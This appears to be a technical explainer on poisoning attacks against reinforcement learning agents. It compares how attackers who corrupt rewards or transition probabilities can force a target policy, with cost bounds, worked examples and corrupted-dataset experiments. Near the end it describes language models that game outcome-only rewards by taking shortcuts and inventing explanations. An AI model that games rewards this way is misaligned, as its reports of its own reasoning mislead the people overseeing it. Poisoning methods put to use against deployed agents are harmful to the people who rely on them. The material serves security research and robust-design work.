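R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · Σ P(s,a,s′) · max Q(s′,a′)

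where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Under the chosen Q-values, that maximum is 0.1 in every state, so the probabilities drop out. With γ = 0.9, every target action gets a reward of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 and every other action gets −0.09. These two numbers install any target policy in any finite MDP.

The attack can have a high cost because it discards the original rewards, but it proves that a successful attack exists. This guarantee requires that the attacker can choose any reward and can set different rewards for different actions in the same state. The tutorial notes that some target policies cannot be achieved if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that in some environments with bounded rewards, every low-cost reward attack fails.

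### Why a transition attack may not exist

An attacker who changes transitions also changes how often the agent visits each state. The shares μ(s) are no longer constants, because they have to satisfy

μ(s) = Σ μ(s′) · P(s′, π(s′), s)

where the sum runs over all states s′ from which the agent could arrive. Both μ and P are now unknown, and the equation multiplies them together. Rakhsha and colleagues need one set of these quadratic equations for the target policy and another for each neighbor. In general, the resulting problem isn't convex.

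Suppose we change the example so that x leads to a middle state M with chance p, and M leads to H with chance q. If either step fails, the agent ends up in L. The chance that x leads to H is then p × q. Both chances start at 0.8, and the attacker has to lower the product to 0.25 or less. Lowering p to 0.3 works, since 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and so does lowering q to 0.3. But the attack halfway between these two sets both chances to 0.55, which fails because 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. A solver that starts near one of the successful attacks may therefore never find the other, even if the other requires a smaller change.

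This only makes attacks harder to find. Whether one exists depends on the rewards, and Rakhsha and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it does. They look at an attack that redirects non-target actions towards a sink, which is the state with the lowest value under the target policy. The attack works if every non-target action a that needs changing satisfies

R(s,π(s)) − R(s,a) + B(s) − V_min − δ · span ≥ ε · (1 + D)

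where π is the target policy. On the left, R(s,π(s)) − R(s,a) is how much more the target action pays immediately, and B(s) − V_min is how much better its expected next state is than the sink. The term δ · span is a small correction. The attacker may not reduce any probability below a fraction δ of its original value, so an action can't lead to the sink every time. This rule keeps every state reachable.

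On the right, D is the longest average time the target policy takes to get from one state to another. It appears because the margin applies to average reward. A worse action in a state the agent rarely visits hardly lowers the average, so the attacker has to make the action much worse to create a margin of ε. If the agent takes up to nine steps to get back to s, a margin of 0.1 can require a difference of 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1 between the values of the two actions.

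The proof also tells the attacker what share of an action's probability to redirect. The small example has a margin on Q-values, so 0.1 can stand in for ε · (1 + D), and δ can be 0. The target action starts 1.8 behind. If x always led to L, x would be worth 0 and y would be 5.4 ahead. The share to redirect is

(1.8 + 0.1) / (1.8 + 5.4) = 0.264

Redirecting 26.4% of x's probability to L lowers its chance of reaching H from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.736 = 0.589, the same figure as before. When x gives an immediate reward of 10, y would still be worth 4.6 less than x even if x always led to L, so no redirected share is large enough to make y the better choice.

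The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it only considers attacks that leave the target actions unchanged. For example, the condition fails when x gives an immediate reward of 7, but an attacker can still succeed by also raising y's chance of reaching H. Theorem 2 also gives a lower bound on the attack's cost, but this bound is close to zero for the small δ used in the paper's experiments (0.0001).

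Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agree that attacks on rewards alone always exist, while attacks on transitions alone may not. They add that nobody had formally analyzed how hard such attacks are to compute. They study a related attack, in which the attacker controls another agent in the victim's environment and so changes the victim's rewards and transitions indirectly. They prove that deciding whether this attack can succeed is NP-hard. The difficulty again comes from quadratic constraints, since the other agent's policy affects both what happens in each state and how often the victim gets there. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that transition attacks might also be NP-hard.

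One of their examples shows how an indirect attack can fail. The victim earns 1 for matching the other agent's action, a or b, and a fixed amount r for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing but controls only the other agent's actions. If the other agent picks a and b equally often, the victim averages 0.5 by choosing either one, and any other mix lets it earn more by choosing the more frequent one. The attack therefore works only if r is at least 0.5 plus the margin. An attacker who could set rewards directly would raise r above 1.

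### The four-state chain

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on a chain of four states, s₀ to s₃, with two actions, left and right. An action moved the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and to a random state otherwise. The reward depended only on the state. It was 0.5 in s₁ and s₂ and −0.5 in s₃, and they varied it from −5 to 5 in s₀. The target policy was to go right in every state.

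As the margin increased from 0 to 1, reward attacks always succeeded, but the attack cost grew. Transition attacks became infeasible above a margin of 0.85, or 0.75 in the journal version, which uses discounted rewards with γ = 0.99. Both versions report the same pattern in a navigation task with nine states.

These limits may be slightly too low, because the solver for unrestricted transition attacks is a heuristic and can miss an attack that exists. It tries many random changes that help the target policy and then improves on each.

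The chain is also a favorable environment for transition attacks. Left and right give the same reward in each state, so the target action never has the kind of immediate disadvantage that makes the attack impossible when x gives a reward of 10. As long as some states are more valuable than others, the attacker can achieve a small enough margin by making the other actions lead to the worst state. The experiment shows that large margins can be impossible to achieve, but when actions in the same state give different rewards, even a tiny margin can be impossible.

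The computational gap was much wider. The conference paper gives these run times:

| Attack | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, any action | 0.011 s | 0.83 s |
| Transitions, any action | 3.3 s | 157 s |
| Rewards, non-target actions only | 0.0003 s | 0.62 s |
| Transitions, non-target actions only | 0.034 s | 1.17 s |

With 100 states, an unrestricted transition attack took about 190 times as long to compute as an unrestricted reward attack, and its solution was approximate. When the attacker could change only non-target actions, the transition attack took about twice as long as the reward attack.

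### Leaving the target actions alone

A non-target-only attack makes the transition problem convex because it leaves the target policy's behavior unchanged. An agent that follows the target policy still visits each state as often as before, takes as long to travel between states and earns the same rewards, so the attacker can calculate all of these in advance.

The only unknowns left are the probabilities for the non-target actions. In the example with the middle state M, the agent has only one action in M, so that action counts as a target action and q stays at 0.8. The condition p × q ≤ 0.25, which had two unknowns, then becomes 0.8p ≤ 0.25, or p ≤ 0.3125.

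The average-reward margin needs one more step, because it depends on how often a neighbor visits the state where it differs from the target. Rakhsha and colleagues use the fact that this share of time is 1 divided by the average number of steps between visits. If the neighbor takes action a in s, the average number of steps before it returns to s is

1 + Σ P(s,a,s′) · T(s′,s)

where the sum covers every state s′ other than s, and T(s′,s) is the average time the target policy takes to get from s′ back to s. The attack doesn't change T, so the expression is linear in the unknown probabilities, and so is the whole constraint.

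The problem also splits into smaller ones, one for each non-target action in each state. The chain with 100 states gives 100 small problems, each about where a single action should lead. The attacker can solve them independently because changing one non-target action doesn't affect the comparison for any other.

Reward attacks therefore lose much of their computational advantage, but the difference in feasibility remains. A reward attack on non-target actions always exists, because the construction in the proof of Theorem 1 only lowers the rewards of those actions. A transition attack may not exist, and restricting it to non-target actions makes failure more common. In the small example, the restricted attack fails when the immediate reward for x exceeds 5.3, whereas an attacker who can also change the transitions of y succeeds up to 8.9.

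For these restricted attacks, though, the attacker can determine whether one exists. It makes each non-target action lead to the most damaging state as often as the rules allow, then checks whether the target action is far enough ahead. If it isn't, no attack of this kind can work.

The restriction can also force the attacker to make larger changes. In the chain, Rakhsha and colleagues measured the largest change to any state-action pair and found that it could be much smaller for the unrestricted versions of both attacks. If the agent plans from a poisoned model, the attacker has to choose between an attack that makes smaller changes and one that is easier to compute. If the agent learns online, leaving the target actions alone usually requires less change in the long run.

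### Attacking an agent that learns online

Against an online learner, the attacker draws the rewards and next states from a poisoned MDP in which the target policy is best by a margin. Every deviation from that policy then adds to the agent's regret, so an agent with low regret can't deviate often. Rakhsha and colleagues' Lemma 2 makes this precise:

expected deviations ≤ (μ_max / ε) · (expected regret + 2 · V_max)

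Here μ_max is the largest share of time any neighbor policy spends in the state where it differs from the target policy, and V_max is the largest absolute state value under the target policy. Neither changes during training.

Suppose the agent's regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, ε is 0.1 and μ_max is 1. After a million steps the regret is about 1,000, so, ignoring the constant V_max term, the agent has deviated from the target policy in at most about 10,000 steps, or 1% of them. After 100 million steps, the limit is about 0.1%. A better learner has lower regret and so adopts the attacker's policy sooner. The argument applies to both reward and transition attacks because it only requires a poisoned MDP in which the target policy is best, though a transition attack may not be able to produce one.

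In the small example, the attacker changes the rewards much less in total by leaving the target actions alone. Suppose the agent plays 10,000 rounds and tries x in 200 of them before settling on y. If the attacker cuts the reward for x by 1.9, the total change is 200 × 1.9 = 380, and the average change per round keeps falling as the agent stops trying x. If the attacker raises the reward for y by 1.9 instead, y wins by the same margin, but the total change is 9,800 × 1.9 = 18,620, and the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as the agent learns. The attacker also has to keep changing rewards if it cuts x by 0.95 and raises y by 0.95, although this is a smaller attack by the measure that suits a planning agent.

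Theorems 3 and 4 in the conference paper use this to derive upper bounds on the total cost of reward and transition attacks, respectively. Each bound is the number of deviations times the largest change to any non-target action, so the average cost per step tends to zero whenever the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The simulations on the chain used UCRL, a learning algorithm whose regret grows this slowly. Both kinds of non-target-only attack forced the agent to follow the target policy while their average cost fell. The total cost of the unrestricted attacks kept growing in proportion to time.

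The average cost does not keep falling against every learner. In the journal version, Rakhsha and colleagues ran a non-target-only attack on both rewards and transitions against Q-learning, a common algorithm that updates a table of Q-values after each step. The attack worked, but its average cost levelled off above zero because the agent kept exploring at a small constant rate and so never stopped taking non-target actions.

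In the online setting, UCRL's regret also depends on how long it takes to travel between states. A transition attack that makes some states very hard to reach can therefore slow the agent's learning, including its learning of the target policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues advise choosing δ to suit the length of training. Reward attacks don't change travel times. A transition attack that changes only the transitions of non-target actions limits the delay, because the agent can still get from any state to any other by taking the target actions.

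## Which moves a policy more, a small change in rewards or in transition probabilities?

A reward attacker can always succeed, but may need a larger change than a transition attacker. Per unit, a change in transitions can move an agent's Q-values much further than a change in rewards can, especially when the agent looks far ahead. Whether the policy also changes depends mostly on how close the agent's best two actions are in value.

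The claim that rewards are sensitive can mean that a small change to them moves Q-values a long way, that it changes which action is best, or that a designer who writes a slightly wrong reward function gets an agent that behaves badly. Changes in transition probabilities can also have the first two effects, so we can compare rewards and transitions on those, but the third has no close equivalent for transitions.

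### How far values can move

Let e_R be the largest change to any reward. Let e_P be the largest change to the transition probabilities of any state-action pair, summed over next states. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation splits the change in a Q-value into three terms:

Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a) = [R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)] + γ · Σ [P̂(s,a,s′) − P(s,a,s′)] V(s′) + γ · Σ P̂(s,a,s′) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The change in immediate reward is at most e_R. The middle term is the effect of sending the agent to different next states. The most damaging change takes probability e_P/2 from the best state and gives it to the worst, so this term is at most γ · e_P · span(V)/2. The last term covers everything after the next state. If Δ is the largest change in any Q-value, the last term is at most γΔ. Adding the three limits and solving for Δ gives

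Δ ≤ (e_R + γ · e_P · span(V)/2) / (1 − γ)

The bound divides by 1 − γ because the change can affect the agent again at every later step. The same argument works for an agent that always takes the best available action. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves the reward part of the bound for that case.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the span is at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 · e_R + 45 · e_P. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 · e_R + 4,950 · e_P. Increasing the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 10 to 100 steps therefore multiplies the reward coefficient by 10 and the transition coefficient by 110.

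This version of the bound is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to measure how wrong an exploring agent's value estimates could be when its model is imperfect. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from it that reward errors are less severe than errors in the transition model.

However, the lemma overstates the effect of transition changes. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that its proof adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step without limit. If e_P is 0.1, for example, the proof allows the agent's original and poisoned state distributions to differ by a total of 30 × 0.1 = 3 after 30 steps, although two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2.

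Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e_P/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after 30 steps at least 0.95³⁰, or 21%, remains. This leads to a bound that no one can improve:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_P/2))

The states H and L from the small example reach this limit. The process normally stays in H forever and earns 1 per step. If the attacker makes it move from H to L with probability 0.05 at each step, e_P is 0.1 and the value of H falls from 10 to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.855 would reduce the value of H by the same amount.

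The table compares the largest possible changes in value when the attacker changes only rewards or only transitions:

| γ | e_R or e_P | Rewards | Transitions, simulation lemma | Transitions, exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 | 495 | 83.2 |

The figure of 495 is impossible, because no value can exceed 100 when γ is 0.99. But the exact limit for transitions is still several times the limit for rewards in every row.

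These bounds also limit the damage an attacker can do. Lobel and Parr show that an agent planning with the wrong model loses at most twice the value error when it acts in the real environment. With γ = 0.9 and e_R = 0.1, the agent loses at most 2.

### The exchange rate for one action

If an attacker changes a single action in a state the agent won't revisit, the effect doesn't compound. Changing that action's reward by one unit changes its Q-value by exactly 1. Changing its transition probabilities by a total of one unit moves half a unit of probability, which changes the Q-value by up to γ · span(V)/2. In the small example, this is 0.9 × 10/2 = 4.5. The attacks in the previous section have the same ratio. The attacker could either cut the reward for x by 1.9 or change its transition probabilities by about 0.42, and 1.9/0.42 is about 4.5.

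Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, derive this conversion between reward and transition changes for a defender. Their planner allows for errors of up to α in each reward and up to β in each action's transition probabilities. To find the worst case, it subtracts α + γ · β · span(V)/2 from the action's Q-value and then solves an ordinary MDP.

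Earlier work by Derman and colleagues had a larger penalty because it didn't require the changes in probability to add up to zero. In the small example, it would have used the largest value, 10, instead of half the span, 5. Adding 1 to every reward would raise every value by 10 and so double this penalty. But the actual effect of a transition change would stay the same, because it depends only on the differences between the states' values.

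The rate is lower if the attacker can send the agent only to nearby states. Kumar and colleagues note that most transitions are impossible in many environments. In a grid world, for example, the agent can't jump several cells at once. Suppose an agent in a long corridor earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A cell k steps from the goal has a value of 0.9^(k−1), so the neighbors of a cell 11 steps away have values of 0.387 and 0.314. If the attacker can only choose between these neighbors, one unit of transition change is worth 0.9 × 0.073/2 = 0.033. If it could send the agent anywhere in the corridor, the same change would be worth up to 0.45.

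The span can also be small because the agent recovers quickly from bad states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent needs five steps on average to reach the best state from any other, the span is at most 5 for any discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the transition coefficient in the value bound is then about 248 instead of 4,950.

### Why the comparison depends on units

Rescaling all the rewards changes the comparison but not the policy. The exchange rate scales with the rewards, so it would be 450 if H gave a reward of 100 per step and 0.045 if H gave 0.01. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows this dependence in its version of the simulation lemma, where the largest possible reward multiplies the transition term but not the reward term.

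One way to remove the units is to measure a reward change as a percentage of the range of rewards, and a transition change as the percentage of probability that moves. According to the simulation lemma, moving 1% of the probability can then change values by up to γ/(1 − γ) times as much as changing rewards by 1% of their range, which is 9 times as much when γ is 0.9 and 99 times when γ is 0.99. This comparison makes sense if the attacker has to keep rewards within their normal range. If it can write any number into the reward channel, a better measure of a change is how easily someone would notice it.

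### When the best action changes

A change in value affects the policy only if it changes which action is best. The action gap is the difference in Q-value between the best action and the next best. In the small example, the gap in state D is 1.8. If x led to H with probability 0.601 instead of 0.8, the gap would be only 0.009, and cutting the reward for x by 0.01 would make the agent switch to y.

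The value bound guarantees that small enough changes can't close the gap. An attacker can lower the Q-value of x by at most Δ and raise that of y by at most Δ, so x stays best as long as 2Δ is less than 1.8. If the attacker can change every reward, that holds for changes below 0.09. If it can change every transition probability, it holds for changes below 0.02. The changes that would actually produce a tie between x and y are larger:

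| What the attacker changes | Reward change needed | Transition change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action x only | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Actions x and y | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Everything, including in H and L | 0.32 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the reward attacker lowers the reward in H and raises it in L. These changes apply at every later step, so they bring the values of H and L closer together. The transition attacker can also bring these values closer by adding a small probability of moving from each state to the other, but such small changes can't make L better than H, so x remains the better action as long as it is more likely than y to reach H. The required transition change therefore stays at 0.2, and the advantage of transitions falls from a factor of 4.5 to about 1.6. The type of attack that can move values further in the worst case doesn't always have the same advantage in changing a particular decision.

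Most small changes don't alter the best action. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives one example for rewards and one for transitions. In the first, the reward is c times the agent's horizontal position. The agent should go right when c is positive and left when it is negative, so a small change in c changes the best action only when c is near zero. In the second, a treadmill blocks the way to a room with a reward of 10, and a different room has a reward of 1. If the treadmill speeds up a little, an agent that was only slightly faster than it has to give up the larger reward, but a much faster agent can still reach it.

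Xu proves that Q-values change smoothly with the reward function, but that the policy can jump when two or more actions are tied for best. He argues that such ties are common in language models, where many different answers can earn nearly the same reward.

Xu also proves that the jumps disappear if training rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, a method called entropy regularization. For a single choice between x and y, the agent would pick x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), where τ sets the amount of randomness. With τ = 1 and a gap of 0.009, it picks x 50.2% of the time. Reversing the gap lowers this to 49.8%, so the policy barely changes. But the randomness also makes the agent pick the worse action 14% of the time at the original gap of 1.8.

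### Large reward changes that have no effect

Some very large reward changes leave every policy in the same order. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described potential-based shaping, in which a designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a sequence of moves, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every Q-value in a state s falls by Φ(s), whatever the agent does. The gaps between actions don't change. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that this kind of shaping gives all policies the same ranking.

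In the small example, suppose Φ(H) is −1,000 and the other potentials are 0. The expected reward for x falls from 0 to 0.9 × 0.8 × (−1,000) = −720, and the reward for y falls to −540. The reward in H rises from 1 to 101 per step, which makes H worth 1,010. The Q-value of x is then −720 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,010 = 7.2, and the Q-value of y is −540 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1,010 = 5.4. Both Q-values are the same as before, so the policy doesn't change even though the reward for x fell by 720. Cutting only the reward for x by 1.9 would have changed the policy, because the Q-value of x would have fallen to 5.3.

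Shaping can still greatly change how vulnerable an agent is to a later transition attack, even when it leads to the same policy. If the agent receives the new rewards as fixed numbers for each state and action, the span of the value function rises from 10 to 1,010. One unit of transition change can then have the same effect as up to 454.5 units of reward change, instead of 4.5. If the environment calculates the shaping term from the next state the agent reaches, the added rewards cancel as before and the figure stays at 4.5.

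Large transition changes can be harmless too. If a second state had the same value as H, the attacker could redirect all of x's 0.8 probability from H to that state, a change of 1.6, and the Q-value of x would stay at 7.2. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the policy unless we also know which rewards or transitions changed.

### An experiment with reversed rewards

In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), Majadas, García and Fernández tested how often an attacker has to corrupt rewards to ruin an agent's policy. They generated 50 grids of 20 by 20 cells, with obstacles and with goals 20 to 25 steps from the start. The goals were worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and every other reward was 0. Each move had a 10% chance of going in an unintended direction. The agent used SARSA, an algorithm that updates its Q-value for each action from the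 reward and the Q-value of the next action it takes. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the attacker reversed the sign of the reward with probability p.

In one set of experiments, the agent explored at a fixed rate and the attack began after 1,000 episodes, when the agent had learned to reach a goal. With p = 0.3, the attack destroyed the policy of an agent that never explored. Agents that took a random action a small share of the time partly recovered. Agents that used softmax exploration, which favors actions with higher Q-values but still tries the others, didn't recover. When p was above 0.4, all the learned policies failed.

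The average reward alone doesn't explain these failures. If the attacker flips the sign of a reward r with probability p, its average is (1 − 2p) · r. With p = 0.3, every goal still averages 40% of its original reward, so the best policy hasn't changed. The average becomes negative, and the agent does better by avoiding the goals, only when p exceeds 0.5.

The earlier failures probably happened because the agent gives each new reward a lot of weight. With a learning rate of 0.125, each reward moves the agent's estimate one eighth of the way towards that reward. When p = 0.3, the estimate for a goal worth 1 tends to settle around 0.4, and three reversed rewards in a row then push it below zero. An agent that never explores may stop going to that goal and never receive the genuine rewards that would correct its estimate. This fits Majadas and colleagues' finding that consecutive attacks do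 the most damage.

It also explains why attacking more often can take fewer attacks in total. With p = 0.3, the attacker needed more than 1,000 reversals to destroy the policies of the agents that explored most. With p = 0.7, it needed fewer than 400 for those that still followed a learned policy. Attacking in every episode roughly halved the number again.

In another set of experiments, exploration fell steadily from 100% to zero over 5,000 episodes. When the attack started at the beginning of training and p was below 0.3, the agent learned to reach the goal in only a few more steps than usual. With p at 0.5 or higher, it failed in every episode.

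These experiments show that frequent reward corruption can ruin a policy, but they don't show that small changes can, because turning a reward of 1 into −1 is a change of 2, twice the range of the original rewards. The attacker never changed the transitions, so the results can't show whether a policy is more sensitive to changes in rewards or in transitions.

### Corrupting rewards and next states side by side

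Yang and colleagues corrupted either the recorded rewards or the recorded next states in fixed datasets, so their results allow a direct comparison. They tested several learning algorithms on three simulated robots. The random next-state attack was the noise described in the first section, and the random reward attack replaced the reward with a number between −30 and 30, again in 30% of the records. The adversarial reward attack reversed the sign of the reward, and the adversarial next-state attack searched within one standard deviation for the next state with the lowest estimated value.

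The table shows average scores across the three robots for five standard algorithms. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert:

| Algorithm | Random, rewards | Random, next states | Adversarial, rewards | Adversarial, next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 15 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| MSG | 20 | 7 | 27 | 0 |
| CQL | 58 | 10 | 38 | 1 |
| SQL | 43 | 25 | 60 | 11 |
| IQL | 59 | 19 | 58 | 9 |

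Corrupting next states lowered the score more than corrupting rewards did in 29 of the 30 pairs of robot and algorithm. The exception was CQL on one robot, where both adversarial attacks reduced the score to just below zero.

Yang and colleagues trace some of the damage to the targets the agent learns from. Each update moves a Q-value towards the target r + γ · V(s′), where r and s′ come from a record in the dataset. They found that false next states produced a few very extreme targets, whereas false rewards had little effect on the spread of the targets. A false next state may look unlike anything in the dataset, so the agent can badly misestimate its value, and later updates can pass this error on to other states.

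The two attacks have no common unit, so this doesn't show how large a reward change matches a given transition change. One standard deviation is a modest distance for a robot's state. But if an action's transition probabilities are estimated from the records, falsifying 30% of the records can move up to 30% of the probability. That is a large change, up to 0.6 when the absolute differences in probability are added up. Yang and colleagues chose the wide range for random rewards because they had noticed these algorithms tolerate small reward noise but fail under large noise. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) also uses a harsher reward attack for this reason. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) keeps the same scale for next-state noise and also corrupts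 the data the agent collects online. These experiments therefore compare strong reward attacks with strong next-state attacks, and provide little evidence about very small changes to either.

Some agents that learn from fixed datasets need hardly any information from the rewards. Li and colleagues replaced all the rewards in common benchmark datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a task in which a one-legged robot must hop forward, agents trained on these altered rewards often performed much better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. Li and colleagues found similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

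Their explanation is that many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to actions whose results don't appear in the dataset. The agent therefore learns to stay in situations the dataset covers. In many datasets, this is also a good way to do the task, because the recording stopped after a failure. If the recordings of a robot end when it falls, an agent that stays within the data has to keep the robot upright, whatever rewards it receives.

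This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' proof that a reward attack always exists against their learner, because that learner treats its estimated model as accurate and isn't pessimistic. Li and colleagues also warn that if the data is biased in an unhelpful direction, even the correct rewards won't produce good behavior. Their results may help explain why corrupted next states do so much damage to pessimistic agents. These agents use the recorded next states to work out which actions keep them within the data, so false next states can undermine the behavior that protects them from false rewards.

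### Rewards that don't say what the designer wants

Rewards also have a reputation for being sensitive because they are hard to write. Xu describes language models that are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Such a model can find a shortcut to the answer and then invent an explanation, or it may ignore instructions about length or format. He calls this the "clever slacker" problem. It can happen without an attacker, because an agent can do well by a reward function that leaves out something the designer wanted.

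These omissions are worse when two behaviors earn the same reward. If honest reasoning and a shortcut both earn 1, the designer can't predict which the model will use. A penalty of 0.001 per extra sentence would favor the shortcut if it is shorter, while a bonus of 0.01 for showing valid steps could favor honest reasoning. Either change can determine what the model does, even though both are tiny compared with the reward for a correct answer. Xu points out that designers can use such tie-breakers deliberately.

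A small bonus can also have an effect the designer didn't intend. Suppose an agent stands next to both a goal, which is worth 1 and ends the episode, and a checkpoint, where the designer has added a bonus of 0.2 to encourage progress. With γ = 0.9, the agent can step onto the checkpoint and back forever, collecting 0.2 every two steps. The loop is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.05, so the agent never goes to the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this. If the checkpoint has a potential of 0.2 and the agent's starting position has a potential of 0, entering the checkpoint adds 0.18 to the reward and leaving it on the next step subtracts 0.2, or 0.18 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing from the loop.

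A simulator's transition probabilities can be wrong, but the designer can check them against the real environment because they describe what happens when the agent acts. A reward function expresses what the designer wants, and there is often no similar measurement to show whether it captures everything they care about.

The warning that rewards are sensitive is therefore fair for people who design reward functions and for anyone training an agent whose best actions are nearly tied. But an attacker doesn't necessarily get more from changing rewards than from changing transitions by the same amount. A small change in transition probabilities can do more than a reward change of the same numerical size when the next states differ greatly in value, but it does less when their values are nearly equal.

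## What happens when an attacker can change both?

An attacker who can change both rewards and transitions can always succeed, because changing rewards alone is enough. The easiest joint attack never takes more effort than the easiest attack of either kind alone, and it may take much less, depending on how much effort each kind of change requires. Rakhsha and colleagues treated the two attacks separately in their conference paper and added a joint attack in the journal version.

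### Using the cheaper change first

In the journal version, the changes at a state-action pair cost

C_r · |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| + C_p · Σ |P̂(s,a,s′) − P(s,a,s′)|

The exchange rate from the previous section, with a price on each side, shows which kind of change is cheaper. If V is the value under the target policy, moving probability from a good next state s_k to the worst state, s_min, is cheaper than cutting the reward when

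γ · C_r · (V(s_k) − V(s_min)) > 2 · C_p

With the weights that Rakhsha and colleagues use in their experiments, C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, the left side is 0.9 × 3 × 10 = 27 in the small example and the right side is 2. Lowering the value of x through its transitions therefore requires 1/13.5 as much weighted change as lowering it through its reward. But the attacker can only do this until x always leads to L.

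Suppose x gives an immediate reward of 10 and the attacker can change only x. As before, the value of x has to fall by 11.9, and no transition attack exists. Cutting the reward by 11.9 costs 3 × 11.9 = 35.7.

A joint attacker first makes x always lead to L. This moves 0.8 of the probability, costs 1.6 and lowers the value of x by 7.2. The attacker then cuts the reward by the remaining 4.7, at a cost of 14.1. The total cost is 15.7, less than half that of the reward attack. The reward cut accounts for 90% of the total cost but only 39% of the fall in value.

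The table gives the cheapest attack on x for different immediate rewards:

| Immediate reward for x | Rewards only | Transitions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 26.7 | None exists | 6.7 |
| 10 | 35.7 | None exists | 15.7 |

In the first two rows, changing the transitions is enough, so being able to change rewards as well gives the attacker no advantage. Changing rewards helps once the attacker has moved all the probability it can.

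The example doesn't meet the paper's condition that every policy keeps returning to every state, because the process never leaves H or L. It also leaves out the rule that a fraction δ of every original probability must remain, but applying that rule would barely change the cost. With the δ of 0.0001 from the paper's experiments, x would keep a 0.00008 chance of leading to H, and the cost would rise from 15.7 to 15.702.

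### The bounds on the cost

Theorem 1 in the journal version puts limits on the cost of the best joint attack:

(1 − γ + γδα) / (2/C_r + γ · span(V)/C_p) · max χ₀ ≤ cost ≤ ‖C_p · G + C_r · (χ − F)‖

The upper limit is the cost of a specific attack, which changes transitions as long as that costs less than changing rewards, and then changes rewards. For each non-target action, χ is the total fall in Q-value the attacker needs, F is the part that comes from changing transitions, and G is the sum of the changes in probability. When x gives an immediate reward of 10, χ is 11.9, F is 7.2 and G is 1.6, so the upper limit is 1 × 1.6 + 3 × (11.9 − 7.2) = 15.7.

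The attack that gives the upper limit isn't always this efficient. It ranks the next states by value and starts with the best. For each state, it removes either all the probability that the δ rule allows or none, and it stops before the Q-value falls further than necessary. If x gives no immediate reward, its value has to fall by only 1.9, but removing all its probability of reaching H would lower it by 7.2. The attack therefore leaves the transitions alone and cuts the reward, which costs 5.7, while moving part of the probability would have cost 0.42.

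The theorem also has to allow for a margin on policy scores, which depends on how often the agent visits the state in question. Changing an action's transitions can make those visits rarer. To be safe, the attack multiplies the margin by

(1 + γD) / (1 − (1 − γ)D)

where D is the target policy's longest average travel time between states, as in the conference paper but discounted. With γ = 0.99 and D = 10, a margin of 0.1 on scores becomes a margin of about 1.2 on Q-values. The small example has no such adjustment because its margin already applies to Q-values.

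The lower limit holds for every successful attack. Here, max χ₀ is the largest amount by which any action's Q-value exceeds the target action's before the attack, and α is the overlap between next-state distributions, as in the conference paper's bound. The denominator grows with the span because each transition change can have a larger effect when states differ more in value. The factor 1 − γ makes the limit very low for agents that look far ahead, because small changes throughout the MDP can add up over many steps.

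These limits are far apart in practice. On the four-state chain with γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.1 and a reward of −2.5 in s₀, the theorem puts the cost between 0.006 and 9.851. The joint attack that Rakhsha and colleagues found had a cost of 0.831. For an agent that maximises average reward, their attack had a cost of 0.823 and the upper limit was 13.730. The theorem shows what the cost depends on, but its limits are too wide to estimate the cost well.

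### Changing the target actions as well

The upper limit is loose partly because the attack used to derive it never changes the rewards or transitions for the target actions. Against a planning agent, Rakhsha and colleagues measure an attack by its largest change at any single state-action pair, so an attacker can greatly reduce this measure by spreading its changes over several pairs.

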